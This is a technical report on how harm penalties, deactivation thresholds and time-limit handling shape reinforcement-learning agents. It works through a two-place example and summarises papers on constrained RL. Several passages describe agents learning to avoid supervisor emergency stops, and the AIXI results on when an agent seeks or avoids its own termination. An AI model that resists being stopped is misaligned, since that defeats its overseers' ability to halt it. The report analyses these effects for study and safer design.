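# Penalties, Deactivation Thresholds and Accumulated Harm in Reinforcement Learning

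## Penalties, termination and accumulated harm: the basic setting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. The reward is a number that the designer ties to events, such as each metre a robot walks or each parcel it delivers. It usually leaves out some of what the designer cares about, often including damage. A robot that walks quickly may overheat its motors or fall down the stairs. Designers therefore add rules about harmful inputs, meaning anything the agent receives in a step that they count as damage. They can subtract a penalty from the reward for each harmful input, switch the agent off permanently once the total harm reaches a threshold, or do both. These rules affect how long the agent lasts, how much danger it enters and what habits it learns.

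### States, actions, reward and value

At each step of learning, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. The state covers everything about the agent's situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, speed and remaining battery charge. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and learning means adjusting the policy to collect more reward. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still affects the future, such as a running total of harm that will eventually cause the agent to be switched off. It therefore matters whether the agent can observe that total.

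The agent also needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. It multiplies a reward one step away by a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with a discount factor γ of 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward. The discount factor can also be read as an assumption that the process ends at the next step with probability 1 − γ. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore plans as though it had about ten steps left, whether or not there is any real risk of termination.

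The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward under its policy. It equals the reward now plus γ times the value of the next state. Many learning algorithms use this relationship to update their estimates before a run finishes. They move the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus γ times their current estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping, and it produces errors when the algorithm misclassifies the reason a run ended.

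### What the designer sets

A designer worried about harm has three separate settings to choose. A harm charge is a negative reward for each unit of harm, given when the harm occurs. A deactivation penalty is a single negative reward on the step that ends the agent's run. The termination rule determines when the run ends. The simplest termination rule is a deactivation threshold. The designer's software keeps a harm count, which is the total harm so far in the run, and deactivates the agent when the count reaches the threshold. The remaining budget is the threshold minus the harm count.

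With a harm charge of c, a deactivation penalty of P and h units of harm in a step, the agent learns from

task reward − c × h − P (with P due only on the step of deactivation).

The termination rule does not appear in this expression at all. It acts by deciding whether there will be a next step.

Benchmarks differ in the reward they give on the step where an agent fails. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains simulated robots with the help of recovery interventions, documents three examples. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, receives an explicit −1. Go1, a four-legged robot, receives 0, because its reward cannot fall below zero and it loses its bonus for being healthy. The software allows a termination penalty for Go1, but the main experiments left it at 0. Ant still receives its healthy bonus of 1, minus penalties for movement and contact, so its last reward is slightly positive. But failure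 also ends Ant's future bonuses, which would have been worth 99 at a discount factor of 0.99 if it could have gone on collecting them forever.

### Deactivation as an incentive without a penalty

A termination rule shapes behaviour even when both penalties are zero, because a deactivated agent loses all the reward it would have gone on to earn. Reinforcement learning theory treats deactivation as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 at every step. Deactivation therefore carries an implicit penalty equal to γ times the value of the state the agent would otherwise have entered. The designer never chose this figure and may never have calculated it.

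*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) used a driving task in which the agent had to avoid coins. The agent could see the coins, but its only evidence that they were bad was that hitting them could end the run. A learner that explicitly modelled the terminations did better than one that received a constant penalty on termination. Giving the better learner a constant termination penalty as well, or a penalty at each step based on its own estimate of the hidden cost, made little difference.

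A later experiment shows that this incentive can arise even when being stopped carries no penalty. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots under a human supervisor who can hit an emergency stop. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, they further trained an existing policy under an objective that held it close to the original. They set the reward for being stopped to zero, which should have given the policy no reason to change. But the software treated each stop as a true termination, and the policy drifted towards avoiding stops above all else while its rate of successful landings collapsed. Their explanation is that an agent whose run has ended can no longer collect whatever else the objective offers. The strength of the effect must depend on those other terms, because the agent loses nothing by being stopped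 if everything afterwards is worth zero. This result also comes from a single environment.

Whether an agent should end a run early depends on the reward it would get by continuing. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a three-state world where the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or enter the third and end the run. The agent gets zero reward after the run ends, so ending early is a mistake when every step gives +1 and the best move when every step gives −1.

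For the same reason, a designer cannot freely add a constant to the rewards. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged. If the agent can be deactivated, the extra 1 rewards it for staying alive. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for agents whose chance of continuing drops with each violation. They show that adding a constant to every reward adds that constant times the probability of survival to the (suitably scaled) objective. In their walking simulations, the reward is 1 minus effort, and the 1 gives the agent a reason to survive.

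### The two-place example

A very small world is enough to hold all of these rules. At each step the agent picks one of two places:

| Place | Reward per step | Harm per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | 3 | 1 |
| Cool | 1 | 0 |

The agent is deactivated on the step when its harm count reaches the threshold. It keeps that step's reward and collects nothing afterward. The discount factor is 0.9, and there is no penalty for harm or deactivation unless the designer adds one. An agent that stays in the cool place forever is never harmed, and its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

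*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a closely related example, in which going left brings both reward and damage and going right ends the run. The agent is allowed a stated number of units of damage and fails on the next unit, so a budget of 4 in that paper corresponds to a deactivation threshold of 5 here.

### Survival, exposure and task reward

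Whether a rule has worked depends on which measure the designer uses: survival, exposure or task reward. Survival is how long the agent runs before deactivation, or the share of runs that avoid it. Exposure is the amount of harm the agent receives, or the number of steps it spends in dangerous states. Task reward is what the agent earns for the task, excluding penalties for harm and deactivation.

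In some tasks, surviving and earning reward are almost the same thing. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole. The run fails if the pole tilts by 15 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre, and each step before that earns reward. Their agent had no model of reward. It learned which states were dangerous, meaning those that had led to termination, and avoided them. It mastered the task in fewer steps than the standard methods they compared it with.

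In one of the Lunar Lander set-ups that Pronovost and colleagues tested, the supervisor stops the spacecraft if it descends too fast near the ground. The craft can avoid the stop equally well by landing gently or by never going near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method that trains only on avoiding stops, learned to stay up, so its survival rate was excellent but it did not land. In a separate test with delayed stop signals, they found that RLIF landed successfully in 62% of runs with no delay and in about 1% at a delay of 32. A method that also kept the agent close to its earlier policy landed successfully in 99% of runs in both cases.

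An agent can also gain task reward at the expense of survival. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in runs of 300 steps and let it see how much time remained. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a run. This gained distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

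Agents can survive equally long while taking very different amounts of harm. With a threshold of 100, an agent that takes no harm and an agent that takes 99 units and then stops both survive indefinitely. A survival statistic can also hide such differences. Milosevic and colleagues score survival by letting each unit of harm cut the chance of continuing by a fixed proportion, while the simulated process carries on. Suppose harm occurs in only one run in a hundred. If that run brings 10 units of harm and each unit multiplies the chance of continuing by 0.37, the survival score is about 99% and the average harm is 0.1 units per run. If it brings 1,000 units, the score is still about 99%, but the average harm is 10 units. Milosevic and colleagues show that, in general, such a score can stay fixed while total harm grows without limit. A hard threshold limits the harm in any one run, apart from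 any overshoot on the last step, but it doesn't make all agents that stay under it equally safe.

### Deactivation and time limits

Training runs often end for a reason that has nothing to do with harm: the experimenter has set a limit of, say, 1,000 steps and then resets the simulation. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, which describes a widely used software library for such simulations, reserve "termination" for an ending that follows from the state the agent has reached and "truncation" for a cut-off by the clock. After a termination the future is worth 0. After a truncation the agent could have carried on, so the algorithm should use its estimate of what the final state was worth. In the notation of Pardo and colleagues, the learning target is

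r after a true termination, and r + γV(s′) otherwise, time-outs included,

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.

If an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright and the discount factor is 0.99, staying upright forever is worth 100. Suppose training resets every 200 steps and the software records each reset as a termination. If all upright states look the same to the agent, one visit in 200 appears to be followed by no further reward, and the learned value settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 199/200), or about 67. With resets every 50 steps, it settles at about 34. The agent therefore undervalues staying upright by a third in the first case and two thirds in the second, and it will accept risks of deactivation that it should refuse.

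The opposite mistake is to record deactivation as a time-out, or truncation, which removes the incentive to avoid it. The learner then credits a switched-off agent with all the reward it would have gone on to earn, so only an explicit penalty can deter deactivation. After the collapse in Lunar Lander, Pronovost and colleagues used this treatment deliberately. Their corrected learner treats an emergency stop as a truncation with a reward of −1, so that the deterrent is the penalty the designer chose and is not outweighed by the loss of future reward.

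Treating time-outs as real endings has large practical effects. Pardo and colleagues built a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, gave a penalty of 1 per move and stopped each run after three steps. A learner that treated the time-outs as real endings always headed for the nearer goal, while a learner with the correct target headed for the more valuable one. Their Hopper, trained with the correct target on runs of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that handling time-outs properly increased total reward by roughly 10 to 20% for simulated walking robots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks the distinction between time-outs and real endings as the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

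Some deadlines are real, though. In Towers and colleagues' example of a car race that truly ends at the line, a crash just beyond it doesn't matter, and the agent should drive accordingly. As a real deadline approaches, the agent has less future reward to lose, so the threat of deactivation weakens. Measurements of survival also have to distinguish failure from running out of time. *SafeExplorer* does this in its baselines, which assign a cost of 1 to an unhealthy ending and none to a time-out.

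### Other names for thresholds and budgets

Most research on these questions is called safe or constrained reinforcement learning, and it usually uses "cost" for what this report calls "harm". Several papers describe the allowed harm as a budget. Castellano and colleagues use "total damage budget" and "remaining damage budget". *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "cumulative safety budget", *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "remaining safety budget", and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses "remaining budget", which shrinks as costs accumulate. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "limit" instead, with the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "threshold"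 and "safety threshold". Deactivation is called termination, early termination, failure or emergency stop.

Limits on harm can apply in different ways. A budget may limit the average over many runs, so nine runs with no harm and one with 100 units satisfy a budget of 10. Castellano and colleagues require the budget to hold in every run, with probability one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* applies its "safety threshold" to each step separately.

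In much of this work, nothing happens to the agent when it exceeds the budget. The training algorithm simply searches for policies that stay within it. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) notes a separate line of research in which the process stops when the budget is exhausted, which is the closest arrangement to a deactivation threshold. A result about the first kind of budget applies to deactivation only if it still holds when exceeding the budget stops the agent from continuing.

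## What an agent does with a fixed deactivation threshold it can see

Suppose the agent in the two-place example has a deactivation threshold of 5 and can see its harm count. We can find its best policy by starting with the last unit of budget and working backwards.

With 1 unit left, another step in the hot place pays 3 and ends the run, while staying in the cool place forever is worth 10. The agent does better to stay cool. With 2 units left, it can take one hot step and then stay cool, which is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Larger budgets follow the same pattern:

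V(b) = 3 + 0.9 × V(b − 1), starting from V(1) = 10,

where V(b) is the value of having b units left.

| Remaining budget | Best move | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hot | 16.88 |
| 4 | Hot | 15.42 |
| 3 | Hot | 13.8 |
| 2 | Hot | 12 |
| 1 | Cool | 10 |

The agent takes four hot steps in a row and then stays in the cool place forever. It never reaches the threshold, but it takes as much harm as it can without ending its run. It takes the hot steps first because the extra reward of 2 from each is worth more the sooner it comes. Waiting one step in the cool place before starting would lower its total discounted reward from 16.88 to 16.19.

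The agent accumulates harm until it is one unit below the threshold. With a threshold of 6 it accumulates five units, and with a threshold of 101 it accumulates a hundred. For a threshold of N, the agent's value is 10 + 20 × (1 − 0.9^(N−1)), which rises by less with each added unit. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 adds 1.31 to the value and raising it from 20 to 21 adds only 0.27, but each change adds a full unit of harm. A designer who raises the threshold to leave a margin for error therefore increases the harm without improving the agent's survival.

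All this depends on harm bringing more reward. If the hot place gave less reward than the cool one, the agent would cause none of the harm the threshold allows.

### When the agent cannot see its harm count

Now suppose the agent can't see its harm count and has neither a memory nor a clock. Every step looks the same to it, so a fixed rule without randomness must send it to the same place every time. Staying hot brings five rewards of 3 before deactivation:

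3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) = 12.29.

Staying cool is worth 10, less than staying hot, so the best fixed rule is to stay hot, and the agent is deactivated at step five. It takes one more unit of harm and earns about a quarter less reward than the agent that sees its count, which avoids deactivation.

Choosing at random helps a little. If the agent goes to the hot place with probability p at each step, its value is

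10 × (1 + 2p) × (1 − q⁵), with q = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

The first part, 10 × (1 + 2p), is what the agent would earn if it ran forever, and q⁵ is the share it loses through deactivation. The best p is about 0.37, which gives a value of about 12.7. The agent then lasts 13 or 14 steps on average instead of five. But any p above zero eventually uses up the budget, so this agent is also deactivated.

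Whether hiding the count makes an agent more reckless or more cautious depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 3, staying hot is worth only 8.13, so the best fixed rule for an agent that cannot see its count is to stay cool and take no harm, whereas an agent that could see its count would take two units. With a threshold of 4, staying hot is worth 10.32, and the agent that cannot see its count again uses up its budget.

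In this example, the agent could use a clock instead of the harm count, because each step in the hot place is certain to cause harm. It could stay there for four steps and then move. If harm occurred at random, the agent could no longer work out the count from the time. The problem is harder still if the agent must also infer the threshold from experience.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

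Castellano and colleagues prove a general result about what an agent needs to see. In their model, each step does either 0 or 1 unit of damage, and the agent must earn as much as possible without ever taking more than Δ units in a run. In principle, the best action could depend on the whole history so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Castellano and colleagues first show that the ordinary state is not enough to choose the best action. In their example, the best policy goes left Δ times, which earns reward but adds damage, and then goes right to finish. A policy that ignores the past can meet the limit only by going right immediately, which earns the least. The blind agent in the two-place example instead uses up its whole budget. It does so because deactivation only takes away its future reward, and the hot place gives enough reward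 to make up for that, whereas Castellano and colleagues forbid exceeding the limit outright.

Their solution is to add one number to the state, the budget K:

K₀ = Δ, and K at the next step = K now − damage in this step.

The agent fails if damage occurs when K is already 0, so K is always one less than the remaining budget in the two-place table.

The proof has two steps. First, Castellano and colleagues match every history-based policy in the original problem with one in the enlarged problem that has the same expected reward and the same safety. This works because the damage record and the sequence of budgets determine each other. Second, they rewrite the limit on every run as a requirement that the expected number of failures be zero. Because the number of failures can't be negative, its expected value is zero only if it is zero with probability one. Earlier theory had shown that policies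 based on the current state are sufficient for constraints of this form, so the agent needs only the state and the budget.

An agent with a threshold of 1 doesn't need to count harm, because if it is still running, it has taken none. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) treats a threshold of 1 separately, and in this case the agent can judge each action from the ordinary state alone.

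The method's drawback is a larger state space. The enlarged problem has Δ + 1 copies of every state, so 100 states with a budget of 4 become 500. Adding a second kind of harm with its own budget of 4 raises the total to 2,500.

### The smallest budget a state needs

Because the state includes the budget, Castellano and colleagues can replace the constraint with a term added to the value of each action. The term is 0 if the agent is certain to stay within budget and minus infinity if there is any chance that it won't. An agent that maximises this total will avoid every action that might exceed the budget whenever a safe one is available. The extra term doesn't depend on reward, so a designer can work out which actions are safe before considering how much reward they earn.

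That calculation comes down to finding the smallest budget k that makes an action safe:

k(s, a) = the largest value, over all possible next states s′, of [1 if damage can occur on the way to s′, otherwise 0] + [the smallest k(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available there].

The formula gives the budget an action needs if random outcomes are as bad as possible and the agent makes the best choices afterwards. Suppose a robot steps onto a slope and will slide through two damaging patches whatever it does next. The step then needs a budget of 2, even if the step itself is harmless. In the two-place example, going to the cool place needs a K of 0 and going to the hot place needs a K of 1.

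A policy satisfies the limit exactly when it never picks an action that needs more budget than the agent has left. If every available action needs more, the agent may already be in a doomed state, where it hasn't failed yet but can no longer rule failure out.

The calculation starts with k = 0 everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the values of k stop changing. The starting point matters because adding the same constant to every k gives another solution, and starting from zero leads to the smallest one.

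The formula uses only whether a transition can happen, and its probability plays no part. Castellano and colleagues show that this makes k cheap to learn. If the rarest possible transition has probability μ, the learner needs about

(1/μ) × log(2 × states² × actions / δ)

samples of each action in each state to find every transition with probability 1 − δ. For 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,430 samples each. The disadvantage is that a one-in-a-million chance of damage counts the same as a certainty, so the rule can forbid actions that most designers would accept.

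The sampling also assumes a simulator that can start from any state. Outside a simulator, the agent has to suffer some harm to learn where it occurs. Castellano and colleagues study an agent choosing among machines that each do damage with an unknown probability. If the agent rules out a machine after one sign of damage, it pulls a machine with a 5% chance of damage at most 20 times on average before dropping it. They count all of those pulls as exposure, although only the last one does any damage.

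### Changing the reward once the budget is spent

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the same idea to standard learning algorithms and to harm that comes in fractions of a unit. The name is short for "safety augmented". Their method is a layer of software around the simulation, so the learning algorithm itself needs almost no changes. The layer tracks the remaining budget z, which starts at the full budget, and passes it to the agent as part of the state. It also changes the reward:

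reward = task reward while z is 0 or more, and −n at every step once z is below 0.

If n were infinite, any optimal policy with a finite total would stay within the budget with probability one. Training needs a finite n, so in practice the guarantee holds only approximately. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable values approach those of the infinite case as n grows.

When the agent exceeds its harm budget, the run continues, but the agent receives −n at every step instead of the task reward. With n = 0, it receives no reward from then on, which for learning is the same as deactivation without a penalty. Sootla and colleagues tested n = 0 and several larger values on a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to balance. They designed the task so that reward and harm rose together, and they set the budget at 40.

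With n = 0, the trained policies took 37.6 units of harm on average, or 94% of the budget. For n from 10 to 100,000, the average was between 37.7 and 38.4. The size of the penalty made almost no difference to average exposure, as expected from the allowance calculation. It had more effect on how many runs took unusual amounts of harm. There were fewer of these at n = 100 than at n = 0, but they became more common again at 10,000 and above. Sootla and colleagues blame numerical problems, since penalties that large far exceed the ordinary rewards, which lay between 0 and 1.

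They also tested the agent with its remaining budget hidden but the changed reward kept. On the double pendulum, the agent took much less harm than its budget allowed and did much worse at the task. In the two-place example, hiding the count led the agent to exceed its budget. The results probably differ because the penalty was 200 per step in the double pendulum experiments and is zero in the two-place example. An agent that can't see how much budget is left has to stay well below the limit if the penalty for exceeding it is large, but has little reason to if there is no penalty.

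In a second task, swinging up a single pendulum, hiding the budget from the agent did little harm. All the test runs started from nearly the same position, so the agent had used about the same amount of budget by any moment in every run. The pendulum's state could therefore substitute for the count, as a clock could in the two-place example. Sootla and colleagues warn that tests like this can obscure the value of showing the agent its budget.

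### One policy for several budgets

The table for the two-place example, calculated for a threshold of 5, also contains the best policy for thresholds of 1 to 4. An agent that starts with a threshold of 3 is in the same position as one that started with 5 and has taken two units of harm. The total budget only sets the starting value of the remaining budget, so a designer can change it without retraining the agent.

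Sootla and colleagues trained policies on the double pendulum with a budget of 60 and then ran them with budgets of 40 and 80. The policies performed about as well as those trained for these budgets, though a few runs went over the limit. A plausible explanation is that training had not covered these situations, since an agent trained with a budget of 60 never has 80 units left and has 40 left only partway through a run. Policies trained with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to the limits more reliably.

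*Beyond Hard Constraints* extends the approach to agents that learn entirely from recorded data. Before training for reward, the method estimates the least harm expected to follow each action. The agent can take an action only if its remaining budget covers that minimum. During training, the method assigns each recorded step a random budget between the action's minimum and the largest possible budget. The agent can then learn from one set of recordings how to behave under many budgets, including ones nobody had in mind when the recordings were made.

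Sauté RL does not limit the harm an agent takes while it is learning, though some other methods change the harm budget during training to do this. Sauté RL also adds one number to the state for each kind of harm. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that methods that penalize harm may need less experience to learn.

### Limits on every run and limits on the average

Castellano and colleagues use their left-right example to compare a limit on the damage in every run with a limit on the average damage. With a limit of 5 on every run, the best policy takes exactly 5 units of damage each time. For an average limit of c, they use the best policy that ignores the past, which goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step.

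When c is 5, that probability is 5/6. One run in six takes no damage, about a third take more than 5 units and about 1 in 40 take 20 or more. The agent gains nothing from this variation, because going left exactly five times gives the same average damage and the same average reward. That steadier policy also satisfies an average limit, but the limit gives a learning algorithm no reason to prefer it.

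Sootla and colleagues found the same problem in simulated robots. In one task, a robot has to reach a goal near an unsafe area with a harm budget of 20. Two of the methods compared limit average harm. Lagrangian TRPO adjusts a penalty per unit of harm until the average meets the limit, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each policy update so that the estimated average stays within the limit. A third method, CVaR, limits the average harm in the worst runs. The figures come from runs during training.

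| Method | Average harm | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 16.2 | 52 | 55 | 2.89 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 19.2 | 52 | 55 | 2.96 |
| CPO | 17.9 | 52 | 58 | 2.93 |
| CVaR | 0.9 | 0 | 33 | 2.90 |
| Sauté RL | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 |

Both average-limit methods met their target, yet at least one run in ten caused 52 or more units of harm, over two and a half times the budget. The target was easy to meet, though, because Sootla and colleagues had set the budget near the average harm of the unrestricted agent. That agent already met the limit, so the methods could meet it without changing its behaviour much.

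In a robot arm task, the budget of 10 constrained the average more tightly, since the unrestricted agent took about 18 units. CPO brought the average down to 9.95, with a 99th percentile of 13.2. The Lagrangian method averaged 6.4, with a 99th percentile of 14.9, although it had not settled by the end of training. Sauté RL averaged 4.5, with a 99th percentile of 9.1. CPO and the Lagrangian method therefore exceeded the budget at the 99th percentile, but by much less than in the first task.

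In the first task, the Sauté robot used about 1% of its budget on average and gave up only a little reward, which suggests that harm there was mostly avoidable. In separate tests after training, a few Sauté runs still exceeded the budget, and a few others stayed safe but did worse on the task.

#### Bad luck and the remaining budget

The two kinds of limit differ more when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an action does no harm itself but leads, with equal probability, to a state where the agent can avoid all further harm or to one where it must cause 2 units. Castellano and colleagues use a rule based on the worst case, which requires a budget of 2. *Beyond Hard Constraints* uses the average, which is 1, so an agent with a budget of 1 may take the action. If it reaches the harmful state, it needs 2 units but has only 1 left.

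The paper proves that subtracting harm from the budget in the ordinary way works when nothing is random. When chance is involved, it sets the new budget after each step to the least harm the agent can now expect, plus whatever part of the budget the last action left unused (adjusted for discounting). In the example, the budget becomes 2 after bad luck and 0 after good luck. The average is still 1, so the agent keeps to the limit on average.

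A designer who deactivates the agent at a fixed threshold makes no such adjustment. In the example, an agent with room for only 1 unit of harm would exceed that amount in half its runs. The method's experimental results have the same limitation. On a benchmark of 38 tasks, its policies kept average harm within the limit on every task and earned the most reward among the safe methods on 16. On one of those tasks, however, average harm was 0.79 of the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been far over the limit.

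The paper also tests the method on records of about two years of shipping in the Singapore Strait. Coming within 555 metres of another vessel counts as one unit of harm. In the crowded situations chosen for the test, the captains' own voyages had a close encounter rate of 30%. The trained agent had a rate of 26% and reached its destination in 88% of runs. A competing method had a rate of 11% but never reached the destination. The other ships in the simulation followed their recorded paths and could not react to the agent, so the results may not carry over to real traffic.

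#### Limits on the long-run rate of harm

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) considers agents that run indefinitely, where designers care about long-run reward and harm per step. It adds a running total z to the agent's state. This total rises when the agent does worse than the permitted rate and falls when it does better. The infinite penalty in Sauté RL's theory would make the paper's analysis impossible, so the paper uses a per-unit penalty that grows with z up to a fixed maximum. If that maximum is 4 and is reached at z = 100, another unit of violation adds a penalty of about 2 when z is 50 and 4 when z is above 100. Bringing z back down reverses the penalty, so the agent's total penalty depends only on the violation outstanding at the end.

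Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the reward lost in learning and the total violation grow no faster than about the square root of the number of steps. The bound on violation per step therefore falls about tenfold when the number of steps rises a hundredfold. The agent knows in advance how z updates, so it can apply what it learns about its surroundings at one value of z to all the others. The calculation is still heavy, because the settings in the proof allow up to about 23 million values of z for a run of 32,000 steps, the length of their experiment on a small problem. In the experiment, lost reward and total violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps. One competing method earned more reward than the best policy that obeys the limit, but its total violation kept growing in proportion to the number of steps.

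A limit on the rate of harm can't replace a deactivation threshold, because under such a limit safe steps cancel out earlier harm. Suppose the two-place agent may take half a unit of harm per step on average. It can alternate between the hot and cool places forever without z rising above 0.5, but after 5,000 steps it will have taken 2,500 units of harm. With a deactivation threshold of 5, the same behaviour would end the run on the ninth step.

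## When ordinary rewards make deactivation attractive

With one unit of budget left, the agent in the two-place example stays in the cool place, because continuing is worth more than one last hot step. Deactivation is worth 0 because no positive or negative reward follows it, so whether it is a loss or a gain depends on what the agent would have collected by continuing. A designer who changes the ordinary rewards therefore changes how attractive deactivation is, even if the threshold and penalties stay the same.

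### Subtracting a constant from every reward

Suppose the designer subtracts an amount d from every reward, perhaps to account for electricity. The hot place now pays 3 − d and the cool place 1 − d, so the hot place still pays 2 more. With one unit of budget left and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent compares

one last hot step: 3 − d

staying cool forever: 10 × (1 − d).

The second figure falls ten times as fast as the first, and the two are equal when d is 7/9, or about 0.78.

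| Deduction | Hot reward | Cool reward | One last hot step | Cool forever | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | Stay cool |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | Stay cool |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2 | Deactivation |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −30 | Deactivation |

With a deduction of 0.8, every reward is still positive, but the agent does better by ending its run. With a deduction of 4 and a threshold of 5, it goes straight to the threshold because five hot steps in a row give it a total reward of −4.10, while its old policy of four hot steps followed by the cool place would give it −23.12.

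If runs never ended, the deduction would lower every policy's return by the same 40 (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + …), so the best policy would stay the best. A run that ends on the fifth step incurs the deduction only five times, which lowers its return by 16.38. The deduction therefore gives the short run an advantage of 23.62 over any run that continues forever. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, because it scales every return equally, including the 0 after deactivation.

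According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible runs from any given state have the same length. Tasks that never end and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but tasks with a deactivation threshold usually don't.

### Short-sighted agents

An agent can also prefer deactivation with the original rewards of 3 and 1 if its discount factor γ is low enough. With one unit of budget left, the last hot step is worth 3 and staying cool forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers the hot step whenever γ is below two thirds. At γ = 0.5, for example, staying cool is worth only 2.

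The choice is much closer at the start of a run with a threshold of 5. At a discount factor of 0.5, taking all five hot steps is worth 5.81 and stopping after four is worth 5.75. The two policies differ by about 1% in value and by one unit in harm, but an agent that takes the fifth hot step lasts only five steps, while one that stops after four runs indefinitely. A small error in the learned values could change which policy the agent chooses.

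Foresight and the deduction combine in one rule. With one unit left and a deduction d of less than 3, the agent accepts deactivation when

γ < 2 / (3 − d).

Subtracting 0.5 from every reward raises the cut-off discount factor from two thirds to 0.8, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.75 would switch from staying cool to ending its run. Adding 1 to every original reward instead lowers the cut-off to 0.5.

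These figures apply when the agent keeps the reward for the step that deactivates it. If the designer withheld that reward, the last hot step would be worth 0. The agent would then avoid that step at any discount factor, unless the deduction exceeded 1 and made staying cool a loss.

An example in Wyeth and Hutter (2025), *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows how much this timing can matter. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the run before the reward arrives. The first reward has weight 1/2, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3. If the agent also received the reward on the step that ended the run, the risky policy would have a value of 4/3 and would be better.

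### Death in theoretical universal agents

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the same problem in AIXI, a mathematical model of a general-purpose agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but theorists use it to work out how a very capable reward-maximiser would behave.

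Some of the environments AIXI considers assign probabilities to the next observation that add up to less than 1. This happens when a program stops producing output, and no algorithm can identify all such programs in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. If an environment assigns one observation a probability of 60% and the only other possible observation 30%, there is a 10% chance that no observation arrives. The agent needs a new observation before each action, so without one it can never act again.

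They compare this with a second definition, in which death is an absorbing state where the reward is always 0. Every policy has the same value under both definitions, because the second only adds terms equal to 0. An agent under the first definition therefore behaves as if death gave a reward of 0, although its model of the world doesn't include this number.

Their next two theorems concern an agent that knows its environment and has an action that would kill it immediately and with certainty. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent avoids the fatal action. If rewards are always negative, it takes a fatal action. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. The fatal action brings no reward in this model, so the switch depends only on the sign of the rewards.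 The theorems don't cover a mix of positive and negative rewards, or actions that are merely risky, where the agent has to weigh amounts as in the two-place example.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself much further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that it would be hard to give the agent a reasonably safe way to end its run.

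#### Why survivors become confident

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate the risk of death from experience, but it can learn only from the steps it survives. Suppose it starts out thinking two worlds are equally likely, and they are identical except that one is safe and the other carries a 10% chance of death at each step. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9, and only its death would count in that world's favour. After 10 steps it gives the dangerous world a probability of 26%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%.

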